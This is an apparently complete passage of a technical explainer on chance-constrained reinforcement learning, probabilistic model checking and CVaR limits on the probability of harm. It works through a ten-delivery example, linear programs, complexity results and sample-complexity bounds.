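# Chance-constrained reinforcement learning and probabilistic model checking as formal limits on the probability of harm

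## Markov models and what a limit on the probability of harm says

Chance-constrained reinforcement learning and probabilistic model checking are mathematical methods for keeping the probability of harm below a small number ε (epsilon), such as 1 in 1,000. In chance-constrained reinforcement learning, an engineer trains an agent to do a task as well as it can within that limit. In probabilistic model checking, an engineer starts from a complete model of a system and uses a program such as PRISM or Storm to compute the probability of harm. Both methods describe the agent and its surroundings with a Markov model.

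### States, actions and policies

A Markov model divides a situation into states, each of which must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. In a Markov chain, each state has a probability for every possible next state. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions. The agent chooses an action available in the current state, and the probabilities of the next state depend on that choice.

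*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A state records the fruit left on each tree, the position of the raven and the last throw of the die, which gives around 22,500 states even for this simple game. The die supplies the probabilities, and players have a decision to make only when it shows a basket, which lets them choose which fruit to pick.

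A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. It may randomise and may depend on the whole past, but many policies depend only on the current state. Fixing a policy that depends only on the current state removes every choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. A run (many papers write "trajectory" or "episode") is one complete sequence of states and actions. The policy, the starting state and the transition probabilities together determine the probability of every event, such as the raven winning.

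A Markov model represents harm by labelling states. In Orchard, the modeller labels the states in which the raven has won. In a safety problem, the people who write the specification label some states as harmful, and these are the bad states. The mathematics provides no way to check that the labels cover all the harm that matters.

For Storm, the modeller writes down every transition probability, but reinforcement learning can start without them. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each, and training shifts the policy towards higher total reward. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the transition probabilities are unknown, so they have to estimate the probability of harm from sampled runs.

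### Ten deliveries

Suppose an agent has ten deliveries to make. For each one, it takes either a fast route, with a crash probability of 0.02, or a slow route, with a crash probability of 0.001. A crash ends the run. The probability of a crash during a run must not exceed the risk limit ε, which is 0.05.

As an MDP, this problem has twelve states. Eleven record the number of deliveries made safely, from zero to ten, and one is the bad state for the crash. The agent chooses between two routes in ten of the states, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies that pick a definite route in each. The fast route saves time, so an agent with no limit would always take it.

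Such an agent completes all ten deliveries without a crash with probability 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817, so its chance of a crash is 0.183, more than three times the limit. An agent that always takes the slow route has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.010, well within the limit. Over 100 deliveries, however, the slow agent's chance of a crash rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095, nearly twice the limit, having passed 0.05 at the 52nd delivery. Only the horizon has changed, meaning the stretch of time or number of steps over which the probability accumulates. A limit of "at most 0.05" must therefore specify a horizon before anyone can determine whether always taking the slow route complies.

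Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a general version for language-model agents on long tasks. If each opportunity to break a safety rule has at least a probability *h* of causing a violation, given no earlier violation, then the probability of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which tends to 1 as *n* grows. The opportunities need not be independent, but the chance of a violation must not fall towards zero. If the chance of a crash halved with each delivery (0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and so on), the chances would sum to 0.04, and the agent could drive forever within the limit.

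### What has to be fixed before ε means anything

Besides the horizon, whoever sets ε has to settle the harmful event, the unit of exposure and the source of the probabilities.

A crash is more clear-cut than most harmful events. Mestres and colleagues define a safe set of states and count a run as a violation if it leaves that set at any step. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add up a cost over the run and count a violation when the total exceeds a threshold, the loss limit *d*. The same run can be a violation under one definition but not the other. For example, a robot that brushes against a wall for one step has left the safe set, but the contact may add too little cost for the total to exceed *d*.

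The unit of exposure is whatever ε applies to, such as one run, one person or a whole fleet. If ten agents each make ten slow deliveries, each agent has a 0.010 chance of a crash, and if their crashes are independent, the chance of at least one crash is 0.095. The fleet therefore exceeds the limit even though each agent meets it. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) discusses someone who can dump a toxic chemical in either a pond or a river. Using the pond gives one neighbour a 1-in-1,000 chance of harmful exposure, while using the river gives each of a million people downstream a 1-in-a-million chance. A per-person limit between those two figures forbids using the pond and allows using the river. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that using the river harms somebody is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

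Independence is often a poor assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure. If they stand in the same factory hall, one fire can destroy them all, so the chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion. For the delivery fleet, a shared fault that crashed either all ten agents or none would lower the chance of any crash from 0.095 to 0.010. But all ten agents would crash together, so the expected number of crashes would stay at about 0.1.

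Rocket-launch regulation shows what a fully specified limit looks like. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* cover an orbital launch from liftoff through orbital insertion, and list the hazards that count: debris, toxic release and distant blast effects. They set one limit for the public as a whole, an expected 1 × 10⁻⁴ casualties, and another for any individual member of the public, a 1 × 10⁻⁶ probability of becoming a casualty per launch. (Both exclude people working at neighbouring sites, who have looser limits.)

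The same rule requires a statistically valid analysis, so the source of the probabilities matters. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), a valid analysis has to allow for small samples and for how well the data apply to the particular vehicle. The delivery example assumes its probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001, so its calculated risk of 0.010 is only as reliable as the assumed 0.001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that outside textbooks almost nobody knows a probability exactly, and treating one as known is a simplification. That simplification is much safer for a component with a long failure record than for a new one whose failure rate experts have guessed.

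### Forbidding harm and limiting risk

A rule against causing harm differs from a rule against imposing a risk of harm greater than ε. Smith imagines someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never learns of it, so nobody is harmed, but the act still has features of a rights violation. For example, a bystander could rightly have used force to prevent it.

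A bare ban on harm also gives an agent little guidance, because the agent has to act before it can know which runs will end badly. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three ways of extending an absolute prohibition to uncertain cases. The first forbids any act with a nonzero chance of violating the prohibition, so the delivery agent could never leave the depot. The second forbids only acts that are certain to violate it, which would rule out neither route. The third sets a threshold for the chance of violation. A chance constraint takes this third approach by requiring that the probability of violation be at most ε.

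Huemer's objection to thresholds is that two acts can each fall below the limit and together exceed it. One fast delivery carries a risk of 0.02 and two carry 0.040, but three carry 0.059, which is over the limit. If ε applied to each delivery separately, every fast delivery would pass, yet the risk over a run of ten would be 0.183. The formal methods avoid this by applying ε to the whole run, so a policy for all ten deliveries passes or fails as a unit. This mostly moves the problem, because someone still has to decide where a run begins and ends. A single run of 100 slow deliveries would be forbidden because its risk is 0.095, but an operator could book the same deliveries as ten runs of ten, each with a permitted risk of 0.010.

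A risk below ε does not make an act permissible either. In another of Smith's cases, the player first picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. With six chambers the risk is 1 in 600,000, which would satisfy a limit of 1 in 500,000, but the act still seems to violate the victim's rights. The probability does not include the reasons for taking the risk or who gains from it.

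The limit is on the probability of a crash, so no single run can show whether a policy complies. The all-fast agent breaks the limit, yet about 82 of every 100 of its runs end without a crash, while about one in 100 runs of the compliant all-slow agent ends in one. A single run still provides some evidence, and a crash provides much more than a clean run. An observer who began with even odds between the two agents should be about 95% confident after a crash that the agent was the all-fast one, and about 45% confident after a clean run.

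### Limits on average cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning instead uses an expected-cost constraint. Each step of a run incurs a cost, and the policy has to keep the total cost of a run, *C*, within a budget *b* on average, that is, E[*C*] ≤ *b*. An MDP with such a constraint is called a constrained MDP. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput. Expected-cost constraints are attractive largely because they make the problem easier to compute. As Lu and Yi explain, expected costs are linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair, so linear programming solves the problem when the transition probabilities are known. Limits on probability are generally not linear in this way.

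In the delivery example, the two kinds of limit are equivalent. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, *C* is either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of a crash. The limits differ when some runs can have a much higher cost than others. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. The table compares it with two invented policies that have the same average.

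| Costs over 1,000 runs | Average cost | Share of runs above 25 | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run costs 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 900 cost 0, 100 cost 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 999 cost 0, one costs 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 10,000 |

An expected-cost constraint does not distinguish between the three policies. A chance constraint with *d* = 25 and ε = 0.05 rules out the second policy but allows the third, whose rare bad run is a hundred times worse, because it limits only how often runs exceed *d*, not by how much. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, also depends on how large those losses are.

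Trained policies show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on a simulated navigation task with a cost budget of 25. Only constrained policy optimization kept its average cost within the budget, at 19, but its worst 10% of runs averaged 139.

Averages can also hide problems within a run. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that low costs early on can offset high costs later, so a policy can meet its overall budget and still behave unacceptably after certain histories. The paper proposes imposing the constraint anew from every history the agent can reach.

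A strict enough limit on expected cost also limits the probability of a high cost. For costs that are never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(*C* > *d*) ≤ E[*C*]/*d*. With *d* = 25 and ε = 0.05, an average cost of 1.25 or less is sufficient. But this limit would rule out the policy that costs exactly 10 every time, even though its cost never exceeds 25. Mestres and colleagues likewise note that, with a suitable choice of cost, an expected-cost constraint can imply the probabilistic constraint without being equivalent to it.

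The launch rules use expected casualties, which have the same weakness. An expected 10⁻⁴ casualties could mean a 1-in-10,000 chance of one casualty or a 1-in-10-million chance of a thousand. The rules therefore include a separate provision for high-consequence events. The FAA explains that one way to satisfy it is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 10⁻³ expected casualties if it happened.

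### Choosing a policy and checking one

Engineers can use a risk limit in two ways. The first is to choose a policy, by looking for the one with the highest expected reward among those whose probability of violation is at most ε. This is the problem Lu and Yi set out to solve. In the delivery example, engineers would work out how many fast trips the agent can make while keeping its probability of violation at or below 0.05.

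They can also check an existing policy. Fixing the policy settles every choice, which reduces the MDP to its induced Markov chain, and the probability of reaching a bad state can then be compared with ε. Volk and colleagues write such requirements in a formal language, such as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), and Storm calculates the probability. Storm can also test whether every possible policy stays below the threshold, which is useful when nobody knows what the agent will do. The delivery model fails that test because the all-fast policy has a 0.183 probability of reaching a bad state.

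## Chance-constrained decision problems: definition and solution

Operations researchers were choosing plans under a risk limit long before anyone applied the idea to learning agents. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) considered planners who face a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Requiring a plan to work in every case is often too expensive or impossible, so a chance-constrained program requires it to work with a stated probability. In *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, Miller and Wagner (1965) then studied limits on the joint probability of several random quantities. Researchers were slow to apply the idea to MDPs. When Xu and Mannor (2011) did so for runs of finite length in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, they found that most earlier work concerned decisions in a single period.

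### Constraints on steps, runs and accumulated cost

A per-step constraint requires P(*s*ₜ is bad) ≤ ε for each step *t* separately. A joint constraint limits the probability of being in a bad state at least once during the whole run, so it requires P(*s*ₜ is bad for at least one *t*) ≤ ε.

The probability of a violation in one step can be much lower than the probability of at least one violation in a whole run. Suppose a heating controller runs for ten hours, and in each hour the room has a 0.05 probability of being too hot. The controller meets a per-step limit of 0.05, but its probability of at least one hot hour depends on how the hot hours are distributed across runs. It is 0.05 if one run in twenty is too hot throughout and the others never are, about 0.40 if the hours are independent, and 0.50 if no run has more than one hot hour.

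Control engineers still use per-step constraints, especially for systems with no planned end. In these systems a violation is usually certain eventually, so no policy could meet a joint constraint. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, consider a guarantee on the whole run more meaningful for tasks that finish.

The third kind of constraint limits the probability that a run's accumulated cost exceeds the loss limit: P(*C* > *d*) ≤ ε. A run can exceed the limit even if no single step is harmful. Xu and Mannor give the example of someone driving to the airport, who cares much more about the probability of missing the plane than about the average journey time.

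### Reaching a bad state: a linear program

A joint constraint is fairly easy to handle when the model is finite and known. Giving a cost of 1 to every run that reaches a bad state turns the chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint, as with a crash in the delivery example.

That cost depends on the whole run, but a policy may use only the current state. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues solve this by adding one bit to the state. The bit starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 if the run leaves the safe set, so its expected value at the end of the run is the probability of safety. In the delivery example, a crash ends the run, so the state already shows whether the run has stayed safe.

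The delivery problem can now be written as a linear program, meaning an optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Let *x*ᵢ(fast) be the probability that the agent reaches delivery *i* without a crash and takes the fast route, and define *x*ᵢ(slow) in the same way. These are the visit frequencies. They cannot be negative, and they must satisfy:

- *x*₁(fast) + *x*₁(slow) = 1, because every run starts with the first delivery.
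- *x*ᵢ₊₁(fast) + *x*ᵢ₊₁(slow) = 0.98 *x*ᵢ(fast) + 0.999 *x*ᵢ(slow), because only runs that survive delivery *i* reach the next one.
- The sum over all ten deliveries of 0.02 *x*ᵢ(fast) + 0.001 *x*ᵢ(slow) is at most 0.05, because that sum is the probability of a crash.

If the aim is to take as many fast trips as possible, the program maximises the sum of the *x*ᵢ(fast). It has 20 variables, far fewer than the 1,024 policies that pick a definite route each time. The solution gives the probability that the agent should take the fast route at delivery *i*, which is *x*ᵢ(fast) / (*x*ᵢ(fast) + *x*ᵢ(slow)).

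### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The solution is to take the fast route on the first two deliveries, take it on the third with probability 0.15, and go slowly from then on. Two fast trips give a crash probability of 0.047, which leaves some of the limit unused, and three give 0.065, which is too much. A biased coin uses up the remainder exactly. If *q*₂ and *q*₃ are the two crash probabilities, the right probability of choosing three fast trips is

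(ε − *q*₂) / (*q*₃ − *q*₂) = (0.05 − 0.0473) / (0.0654 − 0.0473) ≈ 0.15.

The coin raises the expected number of fast trips from 1.98 to 2.13. (The first figure is below 2 because the agent sometimes crashes on its first trip.)

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues prove that mixing two deterministic policies is always enough for one joint constraint, provided the policies can depend on the safety bit. Their algorithm finds the two policies without a linear program. It solves an ordinary MDP in which the agent incurs a penalty whenever a run becomes unsafe, then raises the penalty if the resulting policy is too risky or lowers it if the policy is safer than necessary. In the delivery example, three fast trips are best when the penalty for a crash is just under the value of 53 fast trips, and two are best when it is just over. No penalty makes a deterministic policy with a risk of exactly 0.05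 optimal, so the algorithm finishes by mixing the two-trip and three-trip policies.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also arrive at randomised policies, but from a different constraint. They require that from any safe state the agent stays safe for the next *T* steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Because this limit applies again at every step, the agent may need to randomise in every state, whereas the delivery agent needs to randomise only once per run. They prove that randomising between two actions is enough, with the actions and their probabilities depending on the state. Each action has an expected reward and a probability of safety, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. Randomising gives a weighted average of these points, and the best permitted average lies on a line between two of them. When ε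 is zero, a deterministic policy is enough.

Randomising helps only because the agent is trading reward against risk. Xu and Mannor show that it gains nothing if the only goal is to minimise the probability of violation. A mixture of policies has a violation probability equal to the average over its component policies, so at least one component does as well as the mixture.

One drawback of the coin is that the guarantee holds only before the toss. In 15% of runs the delivery agent follows a plan with a 0.065 chance of a crash, and an inspector who saw the coin land would say that the plan breaks the limit. An operator who wants every plan to comply can require a deterministic policy, but this can make the computation much harder. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with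 a single expected-cost constraint. (No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.) The delivery problem avoids this difficulty because its trips are all alike. If each trip had its own time saving and risk, the agent would have to work out which combination of trips to speed up.

### A threshold on accumulated cost

The linear program does not carry over directly to P(*C* > *d*) ≤ ε. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each between a cost of 0 and a cost of 1, with *d* = 1, so that a violation occurs only if the agent incurs a cost of 1 both times. A policy that incurs this cost only on the first step never violates the constraint, and neither does one that incurs it only on the second.

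Averaging the two policies' visit frequencies gives an agent that incurs a cost half the time on each step. If it tosses a separate coin on each step, it incurs a cost twice with probability 0.25. With ε = 0.1, both original policies are allowed but the policy halfway between them is forbidden. The set of allowed policies is therefore not convex, and linear programming relies on convexity. An agent that tossed one coin at the start and then followed one of the two policies would have the same visit frequencies and no violations. Visit frequencies therefore do not determine the probability of a large total, because they record how often the agent incurs a cost on each step but not whether it does so twice in the same run.

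The remedy is to add the remaining budget *r* to the state. It starts at *d* and falls by each cost as the agent incurs it, and the run is a violation if the budget ends below zero. Let *q*ₜ(*s*, *r*) be the probability of violation from state *s* with budget *r* at step *t*. For a policy that takes action *a* there,

*q*ₜ(*s*, *r*) = Σ P(*s*′, *c* | *s*, *a*) · *q*ₜ₊₁(*s*′, *r* − *c*),

where the sum runs over every possible next state *s*′ and cost *c*. At the end of the run, *q* is 1 if *r* is negative and 0 otherwise. This is a Bellman recursion: it calculates the value at each step from the values one step later, working backwards from the end.

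An example from Xu and Mannor, converted here from rewards to costs, shows why the policy must depend on the remaining budget. The first step costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. On the second step, the agent chooses between action A, which costs 1, and action B, which costs 0 or 3 with equal probability. The loss limit *d* is 2.

| Budget left after step 1 | Violation probability with A | Violation probability with B | Safer action |
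|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | B |

An agent that always picks A violates the limit with probability 0.5, as does one that always picks B. An agent that picks A when it has 2 left in its budget and B when it has nothing left violates the limit with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Xu and Mannor show that knowing more about the past would not help.

When the state includes the remaining budget, running out of budget is another bad state, so the linear program works again, with visit frequencies for each combination of state and budget. In the two-coin example, the state on the second step now shows whether the agent has already incurred a cost. A threshold on accumulated cost is therefore mathematically the same problem as avoiding a crash, but with many more states.

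### How hard the enlarged problem is

The number of extra states depends on how finely the model measures cost. Tracking a €1,000 loss limit to the cent requires about 100,000 budget levels for every original state, and each extra digit multiplies that by ten. Xu and Mannor's algorithm is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time is polynomial in the size of the costs but exponential in the number of digits needed to write them.

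They also prove that deciding whether any policy meets the constraint is NP-hard, by turning the knapsack problem into an MDP. A knapsack problem gives a list of items, each with a value and a weight, and asks whether some selection is worth at least *V* and weighs at most *W*. In the MDP, the agent considers the items one by one. Taking an item of weight *w* earns its value, but the run avoids failure with probability 2⁻ʷ, and failure brings a penalty large enough to keep the total reward below *V*. These probabilities multiply, so a selection avoids failure with probability at least 2⁻ᵂ exactly when its total weight is at most *W*. Some policy therefore earns a total reward of at least *V* with probability at least 2⁻ᵂ exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution.

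Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, found that the problem is harder still when costs can be large numbers written in binary. It is EXP-complete for general MDPs, so the worst case takes exponential time even if every NP problem has a fast algorithm. It is PSPACE-complete for MDPs without loops. Even checking a Markov chain without loops, which involves no choices, is at least as hard as any problem in NP. So part of the difficulty comes from adding up random costs, and it remains when the policy is fixed.

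McMahan gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for chance constraints. It requires that the policy be allowed to exceed both limits slightly, so that P(*C* > *d* + τ) ≤ ε + τ for a small tolerance τ. The algorithm gives each state a risk budget. When the agent acts, it also assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current state's budget. Choosing the assignments exactly is again a knapsack problem, so the algorithm rounds the budgets to a grid. It works with any fixed number of constraints, but McMahan shows that if the number of constraints can grow with the problem, even finding a policy that nearly meets them all is NP-hard.

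The tolerance τ matters most when the limit ε is small. A tolerance of 0.01 matters little with a limit of 0.2, but with a limit of 0.001 it would allow eleven times the intended risk. When the state includes the accumulated cost, McMahan's upper bound on running time grows as the ninth power of 1/τ, so making the tolerance ten times smaller makes the bound a billion times larger. This is a worst-case figure, but it suggests that a polynomial-time algorithm may still be too slow at the risk levels people usually want for serious harm.

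Specialised search can do much better than the worst case on particular problems. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) used random sampling to plan under a limit on the probability of failure. Its algorithm took three minutes to compute a policy for a problem with more than 10¹³ states. The algorithm and its variants ran tens to hundreds of times faster than linear programming, and their solutions were on average a few percent worse than optimal.

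### Splitting the risk over time

Another way to make a joint constraint manageable is to divide ε among the steps. By the union bound (Boole's inequality), the probability that at least one event occurs is at most the sum of the events' separate probabilities. If each step *t* has a limit εₜ and these limits add up to at most ε, a policy that meets every per-step limit also meets the joint one. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces this method, called risk allocation, to work by Ono and Williams in 2008.

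The number of fast trips the planner can allow depends on how it divides the permitted risk of 0.05. An equal split over ten deliveries gives each one 0.005, which rules out every fast trip. Giving 0.02 to each of two deliveries and 0.001 to each of the other eight allows two fast trips. These shares add up to 0.048, only slightly more than the true risk of 0.047.

The union bound is much more conservative when violations tend to occur in the same runs. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) names correlated constraints and a poor choice of split as the two cases in which the method can be very conservative. In the heating example, if one run in twenty is too hot for all ten hours, the union bound gives 0.50 for a true probability of 0.05. The sum is the expected number of hours that are too hot, so a run with ten such hours counts ten times.

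The union bound can even reverse the ranking of two policies. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues imagine a three-step task in which one policy becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and stays unsafe, while another becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. Adding the probabilities of being unsafe at each step gives 0.3 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second, so a planner who relies on the union bound prefers the second, which is twice as likely to fail.

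They also measured the loss on simulated tasks by comparing their safety-bit method with Ono and colleagues' 2015 union-bound method. In one task, a vehicle had to avoid an unsafe area with probability at least 0.6. The union-bound policy had an average cost of 5,822, compared with 4,122 for the safety-bit policy. In a fishing task, the aim was to maximize the catch over 100 steps while keeping the stock above a critical level with probability at least 0.75. The union-bound method found no policy that qualified. When the researchers kept its way of choosing policies but calculated the true probability of collapse, it caught 121.69 units, compared with 130.13 for the safety-bit method. This suggests that the union-bound method did poorly in the fishing task mainly because it overestimated the risk of good policies.

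These comparisons probably overstate the loss for someone with a strict limit. They allow failure probabilities of 0.4 and 0.25, and the gap closes as the required probability of safety approaches 1, at least where a completely safe policy exists. Some of the saving comes from runs that have already failed, since a policy with a safety bit gains nothing by avoiding further violations. Such a policy may even violate the constraint deliberately when that improves the objective.

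The union bound remains popular because it splits one awkward constraint into many simple ones. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it because the planner can write each individual constraint as an explicit formula and pass it to standard optimisation software. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues acknowledge that such methods run faster than their own, but the faster methods need convex safe sets and particular kinds of dynamics and noise. Shen, Jiang and colleagues similarly replace their joint constraint with a limit on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps so that they can use existing algorithms for expected costs.

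### When the transition probabilities are unknown

The linear program and the budget recursion both need the transition probabilities. Lu and Yi ask how many samples a learner needs if it has to estimate them. Their learner can choose any state and action and draw random next states, as with a simulator. Runs never end, but a cost *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The constraint applies to the discounted total.

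Their method first makes the problem finite by cutting the run off once the remaining discounted cost is negligible. For γ = 0.99 and a remainder of at most 0.01, this happens after 922 steps. The method then rounds the starting budget down and every cost up, so that any error makes the constraint stricter.

Next, the learner draws *n* next states for each pair of state and action and counts how often each one occurs. Around these frequencies it builds a confidence set, which contains every distribution that could plausibly have produced them. The safety check is the budget recursion with one change. At each step it uses whichever distribution in the set makes violation most likely:

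*q̄*ₜ(*s*, *r*) = max over *p* in the set of Σ *p*(*s*′) · *q̄*ₜ₊₁(*s*′, *r* − γᵗ*c*).

Lu and Yi call the result a Bellman distributional certificate. If the sets contain all the true distributions, *q̄* is never lower than the true probability of violation. (Interval models, which give a range for each transition probability, use the same worst-case step.)

A rough calculation for the delivery agent shows how cautious this is. Suppose the learner tries each of the 20 combinations of delivery and route 1,000 times, with a confidence error α of 0.05, and sees no crashes on the slow route. Lu and Yi's formula still gives an upper bound of 0.0128 on the crash probability of each slow delivery, about 13 times the true value. Over ten slow deliveries the bound would be 0.121, well above the limit of 0.05. The learner would need about 2,700 crash-free trials of each slow delivery to certify even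 the all-slow policy.

In return, the certificate covers every policy, including one the learner picks after seeing the data. Testing policies separately would require fresh samples for each or a correction for the number of candidates, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. Lu and Yi need neither because the confidence sets describe the environment and do not depend on the policy.

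The learner then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that pass the check with a little room to spare. Lu and Yi prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, this policy satisfies the original constraint and earns nearly as much as the best policy with a safety margin ρ, meaning one whose probability of violation in the rounded problem is at most ε − ρ. If "nearly" means within η, the total number of samples required is of the order of

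|S||A| · [ 1 / ((1 − γ)³η²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the expression leaves out constants and logarithms. They also prove a lower bound of the same form: in the worst case, no learner can manage with substantially fewer samples.

The first term is the number of samples required for an ordinary MDP with no safety constraint. The second is the number required to certify safety near the limit, and it dominates when the limit is strict. For ε = 0.001, the margin has to be smaller than 0.001. With ρ = 0.0005, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.5, the second term is 400 million samples for each state-action pair, compared with 4 million for the first. Collecting that many samples is conceivable with a fast simulator and a small model, but hardly with a physical robot.

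The upper bound also assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that the learner knows the maximum number in advance. The delivery agent has two possible next states, a safe arrival or a crash. A robot that random gusts can push to any of thousands of positions violates the first assumption, and the number of samples in the bound grows with the number of possible next states. Rounding causes a smaller problem, because a policy whose total cost often falls just under *d* may fail the check even when the learner knows the true probabilities.

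The other assumption is a planning oracle, a solver that can find a near-optimal policy among those that pass the check. Lu and Yi do not claim that such a solver runs in polynomial time. McMahan's algorithm cannot directly replace it because that algorithm works with a single known model, while the certificate takes the worst case over a set of models. Lu and Yi have therefore settled, up to logarithmic factors, how much data the learner needs when there are few successors, but computing the policy remains as hard as before.

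## Limits on the average of the worst outcomes (CVaR)

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but not its size. Suppose one policy has a loss of 10 in 4% of runs and no loss in the rest. A second policy has a loss of 10 in 3% of runs, a loss of 1,000 in another 1%, and no loss in the rest. If the loss limit *d* is 5, both policies violate it with probability 0.04, so both satisfy a chance constraint with ε = 0.05. The average loss over the worst 5% of runs is 8 for the first policy and 206 for the second. This average is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall or average value-at-risk.

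### VaR and CVaR

The definition of CVaR starts from value-at-risk (VaR), the smallest loss level that a run exceeds with probability at most ε:

VaR(*C*) = min { *v* : P(*C* > *v*) ≤ ε }.

A chance constraint is a limit on VaR, because P(*C* > *d*) ≤ ε holds exactly when VaR(*C*) ≤ *d*. Both policies in the example have a VaR of 0, since 96% of their runs lose nothing.

CVaR averages the losses in the worst fraction ε of outcomes. With *v* = VaR(*C*),

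CVaR(*C*) = [ Σ *c* · P(*C* = *c*) + (ε − P(*C* > *v*)) · *v* ] / ε,

where the sum runs over all losses *c* greater than *v*. The second term is there because the losses above *v* may not fill the whole fraction ε. For the first policy, losses of 10 fill four of the worst five percentage points and a loss of 0 fills the fifth, so CVaR is (0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 8.

A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average loss in runs that lose at least *v*. This works for continuous distributions, but here *v* is 0 and every run loses at least 0, so the shortcut would average over all runs and give 0.4. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) shows that with discrete outcomes, the shortcut's result can even improve as the tail fraction shrinks.

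### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition is awkward to optimise, because a change of policy can change VaR and therefore which runs count as the worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way to calculate VaR and minimise CVaR at the same time. Carpin, Chow and Pavone (2016), in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria*, give the formula for costs:

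CVaR(*C*) = min over *v* of { *v* + E[max(*C* − *v*, 0)] / ε }.

The expectation is the mean excess, the average amount by which the loss exceeds *v* (counting zero when it does not). For the second policy, three values of *v* give:

| *v* | Mean excess over *v* | *v* + mean excess / 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 206 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The minimum is 206, at *v* = 0, which is the VaR. The total is always smallest at the VaR, because raising *v* by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(*C* > *v*)/ε times that amount from the second. The total therefore falls as long as P(*C* > *v*) is greater than ε, and rises once it is smaller.

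### What a CVaR limit guarantees

If CVaR(*C*) ≤ *d*, then P(*C* > *d*) ≤ ε. CVaR(*C*) is an average of losses that are all at least VaR(*C*), so VaR(*C*) ≤ CVaR(*C*) ≤ *d*. By the definition of VaR, a run's loss exceeds VaR(*C*) with probability at most ε, so it also exceeds *d* with probability at most ε.

The converse is false. With *d* = 10, the second policy exceeds the limit with probability only 0.01, but its CVaR is 206.

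For costs that are never negative, a CVaR limit is less strict than the limit on average cost that Markov's inequality requires. Setting *v* = 0 in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that CVaR is at most E[*C*]/ε. An average cost of at most ε*d* therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most *d*, which guarantees a violation probability of at most ε.

Of the three policies with an average cost of 10, the one with a steady cost has a CVaR of 10 at ε = 0.05. The policy that costs 100 in a tenth of its runs has a CVaR of 100, and the one that costs 10,000 in one run out of 1,000 has a CVaR of 200. A CVaR limit of 25 therefore accepts the steady policy, which the Markov limit rejects, and rejects the other two, including the one with the rare cost of 10,000, which the chance constraint allows.

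Minimising VaR first and then choosing the policy with the best tail among those that remain does not always find the policy with the lowest CVaR. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) gives an example in which one action has both the lowest expected cost and the lowest VaR, while another has the lowest CVaR. The first action would keep the lowest VaR even if its bad outcomes were arbitrarily long.

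### Harm that either happens or does not

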